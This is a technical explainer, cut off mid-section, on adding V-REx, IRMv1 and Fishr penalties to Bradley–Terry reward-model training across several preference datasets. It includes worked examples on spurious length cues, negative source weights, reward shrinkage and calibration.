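# V-REx, Fishr and IRMv1 penalties for reward models trained on pairwise preferences

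## What do these penalties add to reward model training?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgments of responses, fit a reward model to those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that receive high rewards. In that last step the reward model stands in for human opinion, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so its errors can pass into the language model.

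V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), IRMv1 (the practical form of invariant risk minimisation) and Fishr are penalties that a developer can add to a training loss when the data come from several sources. Each compares a statistic of the model across the sources. They are meant to make a reward model rely on what makes a response good in every source, and less on a cue such as length that happens to correlate with preference in some of the data. The researchers who proposed the penalties tested them on synthetic data, images and simulated control tasks, not on language reward models, so much of what follows about preference data is derived rather than tested.

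### Preference pairs and their sources

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one of them as preferred. The labels come from very different sources, as three datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrate. In WebGPT, human annotators chose the preferred response. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on StackExchange answers. In RLCD, the label depends on how a language model produced the responses, for instance whether it was instructed to be unhelpful.

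No single dataset covers everything people ask of a language model, so developers pool several. *RightDiff* (2026) combines about 109,000 pairs from four public sources to cover conversation, mathematics and code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains its reward model on 82,000 pairs, some open and some in-house, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains its models on a mixture of 40 million. The sources differ in quality as well as subject. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) mention spam, bot-generated responses and inconsistent judgments in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*.

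The sources also differ in the accidental cues they contain. One of the four sources in *RightDiff* is a set of code pairs whose makers inserted bugs into working programs to produce the rejected ones. They then removed surface traces such as error comments, because a model could otherwise have spotted the rejected program without understanding any code. A cue like that might identify the rejected response perfectly in one source and be useless in the rest.

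From here on, a source means one preference dataset or data origin (called an "environment" or "domain" in the original papers). There are m sources, indexed by e.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual way to turn preference pairs into a training loss starts from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response i a reward r_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

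P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). This is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) applied to the difference of the two rewards. Write Δ, the pair margin, for the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. The model then assigns probability σ(Δ) to the label that the annotator actually gave. Maximum likelihood means making the product of these probabilities as large as possible, or equivalently making the average of −log σ(Δ) as small as possible. So the loss on one pair is

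−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.693 at a margin of 0, and 2.127 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair incorrectly with some confidence.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Each annotator compares two true rewards, each with a personal error added, and the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution. The model therefore already includes some disagreement on close calls. The assumption rules out a source whose annotators are noisier than those of other sources, so that case needs separate treatment.

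In the standard design, a language model turns the prompt and response into a feature vector φ, and a linear head maps φ to the reward r = w·φ + b. If δ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, the reward difference is Δ = w·δ. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−w·δ)), the same as in logistic regression with δ as the input, no intercept, and a label that is always "yes". Sun and colleagues trace this reduction to a 1973 paper by Springall. In a modern reward model the features usually change during training too, so the equivalence describes the last layer, with the features held at their current values.

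The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −σ(−Δ)·δ. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the weights, while a pair that it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin contributes nearly its whole feature difference δ.

### What the loss ignores and what it does not

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the bias b of the linear head cancels in every pair and its gradient is always zero. Any term that depends only on the prompt also cancels, as long as both responses answer the same prompt. Learning to give one source's prompts higher rewards overall therefore doesn't reduce the loss. In an ordinary classifier, by contrast, the bias can fit differences in how common each class is.

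Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves all rankings unchanged but changes the loss. For two pairs with margins 2 and −1, the average loss is 0.720. Halving all rewards lowers it to 0.644 and doubling them raises it to 1.073, though the model still gets one pair right and one wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that a downstream user needs only the ranking, which is correct for picking the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, however, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the scale of the reward determines how much that penalty weighs, although they can retune it. Two reward models with the same accuracy can still have quite different losses, which will matter for any penalty computed from losses.

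A reward model that gives every response the same reward has Δ = 0 on every pair, so its loss is ln 2 = 0.693 in every source, however large, difficult or noisy. A model can therefore have equal losses across sources without learning anything. The 0.693 figure is also a useful baseline for judging other models. Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on 155,577 pairs from users of Arena, a platform for comparing chatbots, and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs. When they learned a separate weight for each training pair, the test loss was 0.578, which they report as 15% lower than without weights. The unweighted model's loss must then have been about 0.68, barely better than that of a constant reward, though its rankings may have been better than the loss suggests, for the reason given above.

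### A cue that works in one source

The source risk R_e is the average Bradley–Terry loss over the pairs from source e. Pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all pairs, regardless of source.

Suppose there are two sources of 100 pairs each. Annotators prefer the longer response in 80 pairs from source A and 50 pairs from source B. For simplicity, let the reward model have one feature, a bonus s for the longer response. The longer response wins in 130 of the 200 pooled pairs, or 65%, so the bonus that minimises the pooled loss is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The table shows the effect of this bonus in each source, and in a new source where annotators tend to prefer the shorter response.

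| | Source A | Source B | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs where the longer response wins | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Risk with a constant reward | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Risk with the pooled bonus of 0.62 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 0.926 |
| Bonus that would minimise this source's risk | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |

Pooled training adopts the bonus because it lowers the average risk over A and B from 0.693 to 0.647, even though it makes predictions in B worse than no prediction. In the new source, the model ranks four out of five pairs incorrectly.

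Length is here a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the preferred response changes from source to source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows, which show green pasture in 80% of cases in one dataset and 90% in another. A classifier trained on both may learn to recognise pasture. They argue that shuffling the datasets together removes the evidence that the cue's strength varies, which could have exposed it as spurious. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the argument to reward models, which can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by using any feature that correlates with the labels, whether or not the true reward depends on it. They add that labels for the spurious attributes are hard to obtain. The three penalties require only a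 record of which dataset each pair came from, which is much easier to obtain.

Real sources differ in this way too, though less starkly than A and B. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly the labels in three datasets encourage a given trait. Verbosity scores 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.16 in general Arena data and 0.26 in PRISM. In the same order, the scores are 0.17, 0.08 and 0.01 for bold and italic text, and 0.14, 0.01 and 0.15 for politeness. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so length is a weak predictor of preference there.

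Larger and cleaner datasets have not solved the problem either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For grade-school mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one (171 words on average) and with a verbose correct one (477 words). A model indifferent to length should pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons, but none of the five did. The oldest model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against that bias, penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. The direction of the length effect seems to depend on the task. In *Better Reward Models Are Not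 Always Less Biased* (2026), a logistic regression of model choices on length difference showed that every model tested tended to prefer the longer of two short moral scenarios.

### The shared form of the three objectives

All three methods replace the pooled loss with

(R_1 + … + R_m)/m + λ × penalty,

where the penalty weight λ sets how much predictive fit the developer will give up for similarity between sources. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, write their objective in exactly this way.

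V-REx penalises the variance of the risks across sources, which with the pooled bonus are 0.555 in A and 0.740 in B. IRMv1 measures how each source's risk changes as all rewards are multiplied by a common factor, and penalises the square of that slope at the current scale. In the example, A's risk is lowest when the rewards are multiplied by 2.24 and B's when they are multiplied by zero, so the current scale minimises neither risk. Fishr penalises differences between sources in how much the gradients of individual pairs vary. For the length weight, that variance is 0.16 in A and 0.25 in B.

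The papers scale their objectives differently, so a penalty weight copied from one to another may need converting. The objective in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced V-REx, is the sum of the source risks plus β times their variance. Dividing by m gives the form above with λ = β/m, so with four sources a β of 100 becomes a λ of 25. Arjovsky and colleagues sum both the risk and the penalty over sources, so their λ carries over unchanged if the penalty above is the mean over sources.

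Even with λ set to zero, the objective can still differ from pooled training, because the mean of the source risks weights each source equally rather than each pair. *Nemotron-Cascade* includes one open dataset of 10,000 pairs and another of 40,000, so pooled training would give the larger one four times the weight. The two objectives agree when all sources have the same size.

Each penalty acts on differences between sources, so it cannot detect a bias that is equally strong in all of them. This is a limitation for length, because Singhal and colleagues found that all three of their datasets leaned slightly towards longer responses. The rewards of models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Where the strength of the bias does differ between sources, a heavy penalty can remove more than the difference. If annotators in source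 B preferred the longer response in 65% of pairs instead of 50%, both sources would favour length, but a length bonus of zero would still be the only one that equalises the two risks.

That is a loss when people choose the longer response for its extra detail, as they sometimes do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of weakening a reward model's reliance on length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

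## What does penalising the variance of losses do to a pairwise loss?

Suppose that annotators choose the longer response in 80% of pairs from source A and in 65% of pairs from source B. The reward model again has one feature, a bonus s for the longer response. Pooled training on equal numbers of pairs sets s to 0.97, which fits the average share of 72.5%. A heavy V-REx penalty brings s close to zero. An older method that considers only the source with the highest loss helps explain why.

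### From the worst source to imaginary ones

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model for the least favourable mixture of the training sources. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the largest value that

q_1 R_1 + … + q_m R_m

can take when no weight q_e is negative and the weights sum to 1. The expression is linear in the weights, so it peaks when one source has all the weight, and the objective reduces to the largest source risk. In the example, B has the larger risk whenever the bonus is positive. Group DRO therefore picks the best bonus for B, ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. That is less than 0.97, but the model still favours length. The same bonus did worse than a constant reward in the earlier example's new source, where annotators tended to prefer the shorter response.

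Mixtures of A and B only cover sources where the longer response wins between 65% and 80% of pairs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* goes further with MM-REx (minimax risk extrapolation), which allows negative weights. The weights still sum to 1, which makes the sum an affine combination of the risks, but each may fall as low as a limit a, where a is zero or negative. The worst case gives weight a to every source except the riskiest, which receives the rest. The objective becomes

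(1 − m·a) × (largest R_e) + a × (R_1 + … + R_m).

Setting a = 0 recovers group DRO. Because a risk is an average over pairs, weighting the risks is the same as weighting the sources' distributions, and a negative weight corresponds to a hypothetical source beyond the real ones.

| Limit a | Weight on A | Weight on B | Longer response wins in the imaginary source | Bonus that MM-REx picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
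| 0 (group DRO) | 0 | 1 | 65% | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| −3 | −3 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

The bonus stops at zero because a negative bonus would make A the riskiest source and reverse the weights. At a = −5, the share in the fourth column would be −10%, which no real dataset can have. The paper's method allows such "distributions" with negative probabilities.

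MM-REx assumes that new data will differ from the training sources in the same direction as those sources differ from each other, but by more. If that assumption is wrong, performance suffers. For example, in another source like B, group DRO's bonus gives a risk of 0.647, while a zero bonus gives 0.693.

### The variance penalty

V-REx keeps the aim of equal risks but drops the search for a worst case. Write R̄ for the mean of the source risks. The objective is

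R̄ + λ × (1/m) × [(R_1 − R̄)² + … + (R_m − R̄)²].

With two sources, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between the risks, while the MM-REx objective is R̄ plus (1/2 − a) times the gap itself. The pressure to close the gap therefore weakens under V-REx as the risks approach each other, but stays constant under MM-REx. In the length example, V-REx lowers the bonus to 0.63 at λ = 10 and to 0.16 at λ = 100, and the bonus reaches zero only as λ tends to infinity.

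The V-REx paper prefers V-REx to MM-REx in practice because it proved simpler, more stable and more effective. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) instead penalises the standard deviation of the risks, which is half the gap when there are two sources, and shows that this is equivalent to MM-REx. Its penalty weight corresponds to the radius of the region of source weightings that the model guards against. The λ in V-REx has no such interpretation, so a developer has to find it by trial and error.

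### When equal risks identify the right model

Equal risks are only a means to an end, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* supports them with two theorems. The theorems concern data in which a fixed mechanism produces the label from some of the inputs. The sources differ because of interventions that change the inputs but not the mechanism. Both theorems also assume that the model receives every input the mechanism uses, and that the label is equally predictable at every input value.

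The first theorem covers linear relationships and squared error. If, for each input, the sources include interventions that fix it at three different values, then a linear predictor with equal risks in all sources must have the mechanism's coefficients. Three values are enough because, if the predictor has a wrong coefficient for some input, equality of risks becomes a quadratic equation in the value at which that input is fixed, and a quadratic has at most two solutions.

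The second theorem does not assume linearity. It holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose average is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. However, it requires the model to have equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, and the lowest risk among models that meet this condition. The proof uses a source containing a single input, where a model that predicts wrongly has a higher risk than the mechanism does. The set of sources is infinite, and the paper offers the result for insight rather than as a practical method.

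The Bradley–Terry loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, not a squared error, so only the second theorem could apply to it. The mechanism would be whatever turns two responses into a recorded preference, which is hardly the same across WebGPT's annotators, StackExchange's upvotes and RLCD's prompts. Equal predictability fails even with one consistent judge, because under the Bradley–Terry model close calls are less predictable than clear ones. A reward model that output the true rewards would have an expected loss of 0.693 on a pair with equal true rewards, 0.365 if they differed by 2, and 0.090 if they differed by 4.

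Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove under a milder condition that a model that ignores spurious factors has the same risk in every domain. The condition is that the factors that determine the label have the same distribution in every domain. For preference data, this means each source needs the same mix of easy and close pairs, though pairs within a source may vary in difficulty. Real sources will often break this condition too.

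A further difference, according to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), is that invariant risk minimisation assumes that the mean of the label, given the features, is the same in every source, while V-REx assumes this of the label's whole distribution. A preference label has only two values, so its mean determines its distribution and this difference disappears, but the condition on the mix of pairs remains.

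In their linear model, invariant risk minimisation discards the spurious features only if there are more sources than spurious feature dimensions. They extend their negative results to the alternatives, including V-REx. A small preference example shows how spurious features can survive when there are too few sources.

Suppose one response in each pair is longer and one, chosen independently, has bold text. In source A, the longer response wins 80% of pairs and bold text makes no difference. In source B, the response with bold text wins 80% and length makes no difference. A model that gives each cue a bonus of 0.69 has a risk of 0.597 in both sources. Pooled training already produces this model, and the variance of its risks is zero, so V-REx changes nothing at any λ. In a new source where the shorter response wins 80% of pairs and bold text makes no difference, the model's risk is 1.013.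 Developers who pool four datasets can expect the data to contain more than four accidental cues.

### Negative weights on the easier source

During training, V-REx acts by reweighting the sources. Differentiating the objective with respect to the model's parameters gives

(1/m) × the sum over sources of [1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)] × ∇R_e.

The derivative of the variance also contains ∇R̄, but this term vanishes because it is multiplied by the sum of the deviations R_e − R̄, which is zero. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) derives these weights for V-REx. The weights depend on the current risks, so they change at every step.

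Take two sources with risks 0.3 and 0.6 and set λ = 10. The mean is 0.45, so the weights before division by m are

If the average loss is 0.3 on one source of preference pairs and 0.6 on another, the mean across sources is 0.45. With a variance penalty that multiplies each source's deviation from that mean by 20, the gradient weight is 1 + 20 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −2 for the easier source and 1 + 20 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 4 for the harder one.

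After division by two, they are −1 and 2. The negative sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent for the easier source, so each step pushes the model to do worse on it. Qiao and Low call this "unlearning" and suggest that it removes features that help in only one source and keeps those that help in all of them.

That is the desired effect when A is easier because of a length cue. But the easier source might instead consist of code pairs in which one program has an inserted bug, and the model might have learned to find bugs. The weights would be the same, even though the low risk on that source would reflect a real skill.

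When a source's weight is negative, unlearning most affects the pairs that the model already ranks incorrectly, and it makes their ranking worse. Each pair's gradient contains the factor σ(−Δ), which is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. If their feature differences are of equal size, a pair ranked incorrectly by 2 therefore has a gradient about seven times as large as a pair ranked correctly by 2. The unlearning limits itself, because the source's weight rises again as its risk approaches the mean.

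Training can also converge while one weight is still negative. With weights −2 and 4, the total gradient is zero when the easier source's gradient is twice the harder source's. Both gradients then point the same way, so a small step could lower both risks, but it would not improve the objective because the easier source's risk would fall twice as fast and widen the gap. A V-REx solution can therefore have a higher risk on every training source than a nearby model.

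Malekmohammadi and Yu (2024), in *Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning*, show that all weights stay positive as long as λ is below 1/(2(R̄ − lowest risk)), which is 3.33 for risks of 0.3 and 0.6. But Qiao and Low report that the better-performing models usually need a λ above 100. At λ = 100, any source whose risk is more than 0.005 below the mean has a negative weight.

### A one-sided penalty

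Malekmohammadi and Yu study federated learning, in which many devices, or clients, train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Their aim is that no client should be badly served. They object that a variance penalty can achieve this by holding back the clients with low losses, and borrow a remedy from finance, where semi-variance counts only returns below expectation as risk. Applied to source risks, the penalty is

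(1/m) × the sum over sources of max(0, R_e − R̄)².

Only sources with above-average risk contribute to the penalty. Malekmohammadi and Yu argue that this no longer suppresses well-performing clients, and report that it improved fairness and average performance on vision and language datasets.

The protection is limited because the easier sources still affect R̄. Before division by m, every source below the mean has a weight of 1 − λD, where D is the average absolute distance of the risks from their mean. With two sources, the semi-variance is half the variance, so the one-sided penalty is the same as V-REx with half the λ. For risks of 0.3 and 0.6 at λ = 10, the weights become −0.5 and 2.5 instead of V-REx's −2 and 4.

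The one-sided penalty makes more difference when one of several sources is unusually easy. With risks of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 at the same λ, V-REx gives the easy source a weight of −3.5, while the one-sided penalty gives it −0.125. But the one-sided penalty is also zero only when all the risks are equal, so at very large λ it forces them to be equal, as V-REx does.

### Lower variance with the same rankings

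In pairwise training, a reward model can trivially make its risks nearly equal by shrinking its rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a small positive constant c keeps every ranking but brings the risk on every source close to ln 2, so the variance of the risks almost vanishes.

Consider a feature that a developer would want to keep, such as a score for factual correctness. Suppose that the correct response wins 90% of pairs in source A and 70% in source B, and that the model's only parameter is the bonus s for correctness. If p_e is the share of pairs in which the correct response wins, the source risk is

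R_e = log(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − p_e)·s.

The gap between the two risks is 0.2s, so their variance is 0.01s². In this model, V-REx is therefore an ordinary penalty on the squared size of the rewards. The table shows the bonus that minimises the V-REx objective.

| λ | Bonus s | Risk in A | Risk in B | Variance | Pairs ranked correctly, both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.362 | 0.639 | 0.0192 | 80% |
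| 10 | 0.68 | 0.478 | 0.614 | 0.0046 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.642 | 0.669 | 0.0002 | 80% |

The variance falls by a factor of about 100, but the model ranks every pair as before. V-REx penalises correctness more here than it penalised length in the earlier example, where the variance was 0.0056s². The penalty depends on how much a feature's usefulness differs between sources, and that difference is 20 percentage points for correctness, compared with 15 for length.

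A reward model with many features can also reduce the variance by multiplying all its rewards by a small factor c. For small c, the risk in source e is roughly ln 2 minus half of c times the average margin in that source. As c shrinks, the improvement in risk over ln 2 therefore falls roughly in proportion to c, while the variance falls roughly in proportion to c². If the average margin is positive, the best c under a heavy penalty is small, roughly proportional to 1/λ, but not zero. V-REx can also lower the weight of a spurious feature relative to the others, which, unlike shrinking all the rewards, changes rankings. Either effect can lower the variance. One way to distinguish them is to rescale the trained model's rewards to minimise the mean risk, then compute the variance again. In the example, this restores the bonus of 1.39 and the variance of 0.0192.

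Shrinkage matters mainly in reinforcement learning, where a developer would have to retune the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Very large rewards can also equalise the risks. If a model memorises its training pairs, all its losses approach zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows this on an image task, where the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties eventually fell even though the network was trained with no penalty. Group DRO has the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs. When the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, accuracy on the worst group of test images was 41.1% with or without group DRO. A strong penalty on the size of the weights prevented that fit, and worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% without it.

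The effect of the penalty depends on when it is applied. In the V-REx experiments, a heavy penalty applied before the network had learned useful features pushed it towards a constant prediction. In a reward model, that would mean giving every response the same reward. A penalty applied after the network had begun to memorise the training data gave little signal. The best results came from raising the penalty weight λ after about 100 passes through the data.

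### The Colored MNIST test

The best-known evidence for V-REx comes from Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. They flip each label with probability 0.25, so a model that identifies every digit correctly predicts the label with 75% accuracy. They then colour each image red or green to match the resulting label, except in 20% of images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, with an average accuracy of 85%, but its accuracy falls to 10% in the test domain.

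A model that uses only colour, with its confidence fitted to the pooled data, has risks of 0.509 and 0.336 in the two training domains, while a model that uses only shape has a risk of 0.562 in both. Pooled training fails here because it favours the colour model, which has the lower mean risk. Group DRO also favours colour, because the colour model's worst risk, 0.509, is below 0.562. V-REx can succeed because it also penalises the variance of the risks, which is 0.0075 for the colour model and zero for the shape model. In a choice between these two models, it favours shape once λ exceeds about 19. Real networks can mix colour and shape, and may need a heavier penalty to drop colour.

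The table gives the accuracies that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports, along with Arjovsky and colleagues' result for a model trained on uncoloured images.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Pooled training on uncoloured images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

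V-REx and IRMv1 lowered training accuracy by about 16 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. The difference between the two methods is within the spread of IRMv1's repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the penalties, because the paper marks some of its results as tuned on the test set. A developer preparing a reward model for unknown data cannot tune that way.

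The design suits V-REx very well because it has two domains and only one spurious cue. The probability of a label flip and the distribution of digit shapes are the same in every domain, so a model that ignores colour has equal risks. V-REx also beat IRMv1 in variants where the mix of digits, classes or colours differed between domains, but it did poorly on synthetic data where the noise in the target differed between domains. On DomainBed, a benchmark suite of largely image datasets, it scored about the same as pooled training.

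## What does the IRMv1 penalty measure on reward differences?

V-REx penalises any gap between source risks, even if it exists only because one source is harder. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires the same predictor to be best in every source, and allows the risks to differ.

### One predictor for every source

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a predictor h, which turns the features into an output. In a reward model, Φ is the language model and h is the reward head. IRM minimises the sum of the source risks, subject to the constraint that no other predictor on the same features has a lower risk than h in any source.

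Suppose again that the longer response wins 80% of pairs in source A and 50% in source B. The best length bonus is 1.39 in A and 0 in B. No single bonus is best in both, so a representation with length as its only feature fails the condition. For losses such as the Bradley–Terry loss, a representation passes if its features have the same relation to the label in every source. For preference data, this means that two responses whose features differ in a given way have the same chance of winning in every source where such a pair occurs.

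The risks can still be unequal. If the true rewards differ by 4 in every pair from A and by 2 in every pair from B, a model that outputs the true rewards has a risk of 0.090 on A and 0.365 on B. V-REx penalises that model, while IRM accepts it because no other model has a lower risk on either source.

This tolerance can lead IRM to choose a less reliable feature, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021). The paper constructs sources with two features, where a model that meets the IRM condition can use either feature but not both. The first feature is equally useful in every source. The second is informative more often in some sources than in others. If the training sources are those where the second feature is informative most often, IRM picks it, even though it can be nearly useless in other sources.

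### From a condition to a derivative

Checking the condition directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the best predictor in each source for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They first consider the distance between h and each source's best predictor. But as the representation shrinks a spurious feature, the best predictor's coefficient on that feature keeps growing, so the penalty jumps at the point where the feature disappears. They therefore penalise the slope of the risk with respect to h, which is zero at the best predictor and changes smoothly.

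The slope has a loophole of its own. Multiplying the features by a small number and dividing h by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but brings the slope close to zero. To close it, they fix h. They also prove that, for linear models with convex risks, a single fixed number is enough. A weight vector w can be split into a representation and a predictor that is best in every source if and only if

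w·∇R_e(w) = 0 for every source e.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the weights grow in proportion. IRMv1 therefore multiplies the model's output by a dummy scale c, which stays at 1 throughout training, and penalises the mean over sources of

(dR_e/dc)², evaluated at c = 1.

With minibatches, they multiply the slopes from two separate batches, since squaring one noisy slope would bias the estimate.

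Each source gives only one equation. With d weights and m sources, the solutions generally form a surface of at least d − m dimensions, so a reward head with thousands of weights can satisfy the equations for four sources in many ways. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires more sources as the number of features grows. They call this requirement pessimistic because two sources were often enough in their experiments.

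### The slope on preference pairs

Multiplying all rewards by c changes a pair's margin from Δ to cΔ and its loss to log(1 + exp(−cΔ)). The derivative with respect to c is −Δ·σ(−cΔ). Setting c = 1 and averaging over the pairs of source e gives

g_e = −E_e[Δ·σ(−Δ)],

and the IRMv1 penalty is the mean of g_e² over sources. For a linear reward head this is the same quantity as w·∇R_e(w), because each pair's gradient is −σ(−Δ)·δ and w·δ = Δ.

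A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 contributes −0.238 to the average, and a pair that it ranks incorrectly by 2 contributes 1.762, which is 7.39 times as much. The Bradley–Terry model also gives odds of 7.39 to 1 for a margin of 2. The contributions therefore cancel when the model ranks 88.1% of such pairs correctly, and 88.1% is the probability it assigns to being right. Grouping pairs by the size of their margin extends this to any mix of pairs:

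g_e = E_e[|Δ| × (σ(|Δ|) − a_e(|Δ|))],

where a_e(|Δ|) is the share of pairs with that size of margin that the model ranks correctly in source e. The difference in brackets is the model's confidence minus its accuracy. A positive g_e means that the model is overconfident on average, with large margins counting most, and that smaller rewards would lower the risk. A negative g_e means the opposite. When g_e is zero, no rescaling of the rewards would lower the risk in that source.

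IRMv1 thus requires one scale, or one temperature (its reciprocal), to suit every source. The pooled length bonus of 0.62 does not meet this requirement because it is too small for A and too large for B. The slopes are −0.093 for A and 0.093 for B, and the penalty is 0.0086.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proves that a classifier that is calibrated in every source is also invariant, meaning that a given output corresponds to the same true probability in all of them. But an invariant classifier need not be calibrated. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) points out that a model that is overconfident by 0.1 in every source is also invariant. IRMv1 penalises that model,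 although a single correction would fix it in every source.

IRMv1 is more lenient than calibration in another respect, because overconfidence at some margins can offset underconfidence at others. Full calibration gives stronger guarantees but needs many sources. In one of Wald and colleagues' linear models with Gaussian features, calibration removes all spurious features, except in degenerate cases, if there are more than twice as many sources as spurious features. With four sources, that guarantee covers one spurious feature.

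Calibration error may also be more useful than the IRMv1 penalty for choosing between trained models. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on Colored MNIST with three methods and measured both on held-out data from the training domains. Average calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

### A zero penalty without invariance

A constant reward makes g_e zero in every source. Its risk of 0.693 counts against it, but a heavy penalty can outweigh that.

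In the earlier example with a bonus s for correctness, the correct response wins a share p_e of pairs, which is 90% in A and 70% in B. The slope is s(σ(s) − p_e). The IRMv1 penalty therefore equals the variance that V-REx penalises plus s²(σ(s) − p̄)², where p̄ is the mean share, 80%. This extra term is zero at the pooled bonus and grows at first as the bonus shrinks, because the model becomes underconfident on average. The table shows the bonus that minimises each objective.

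| λ | V-REx | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.015 |

At λ = 10, IRMv1 preserves the bonus better than V-REx does, but at λ = 11 it removes nearly all of it. Around these values the IRMv1 objective has two minima, one near 1.1 and one near 0.2, and a small increase in λ changes which is lower. Training could end in either, depending on where it starts. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that their penalty is non-convex and therefore sensitive to initialisation.

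Sampling error can cause a similar collapse. To imitate finite samples, Kamath and colleagues took three sources in which IRMv1 can find an invariant predictor and changed the features' error rates by at most half a percentage point. Only the constant predictor still met the condition exactly, and IRMv1 switched to it abruptly as λ grew. Real preference datasets are finite samples, so a developer cannot simply make λ as large as possible.

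A model that memorises the training pairs has IRMv1 and V-REx penalties close to zero. The IRMv1 penalty is small because a pair ranked correctly with a reward difference of 10 contributes only −0.0005 to the slope. No scale is exactly optimal in this case, since larger rewards always reduce the risk slightly. Computing the penalty on held-out pairs would reveal the memorisation, because the model would rank some of them incorrectly by wide margins.

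Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a less obvious case, a model that matches the best invariant predictor on almost all training inputs and the pooled predictor on the rest. Its penalty is close to zero, but it behaves like the pooled predictor on almost all test inputs when the test data is far enough from the training sources.

### A length bonus that IRMv1 accepts

The failures described so far involve useless rewards, memorisation or unusual inputs. Kamath and colleagues found a failure without any of these in a simplified Colored MNIST with two binary features. One of their examples uses the logistic loss and applies directly to preference pairs.

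Suppose one response in each pair is correct and one is longer. The correct response wins 95% of pairs in both source A and source B. The longer response wins 90% of pairs in A and 80% in B. Correctness and length are independent given which response wins. In the table's new source, the longer response wins only 10% of pairs. The IRMv1 and V-REx rows show the solutions as λ tends to infinity.

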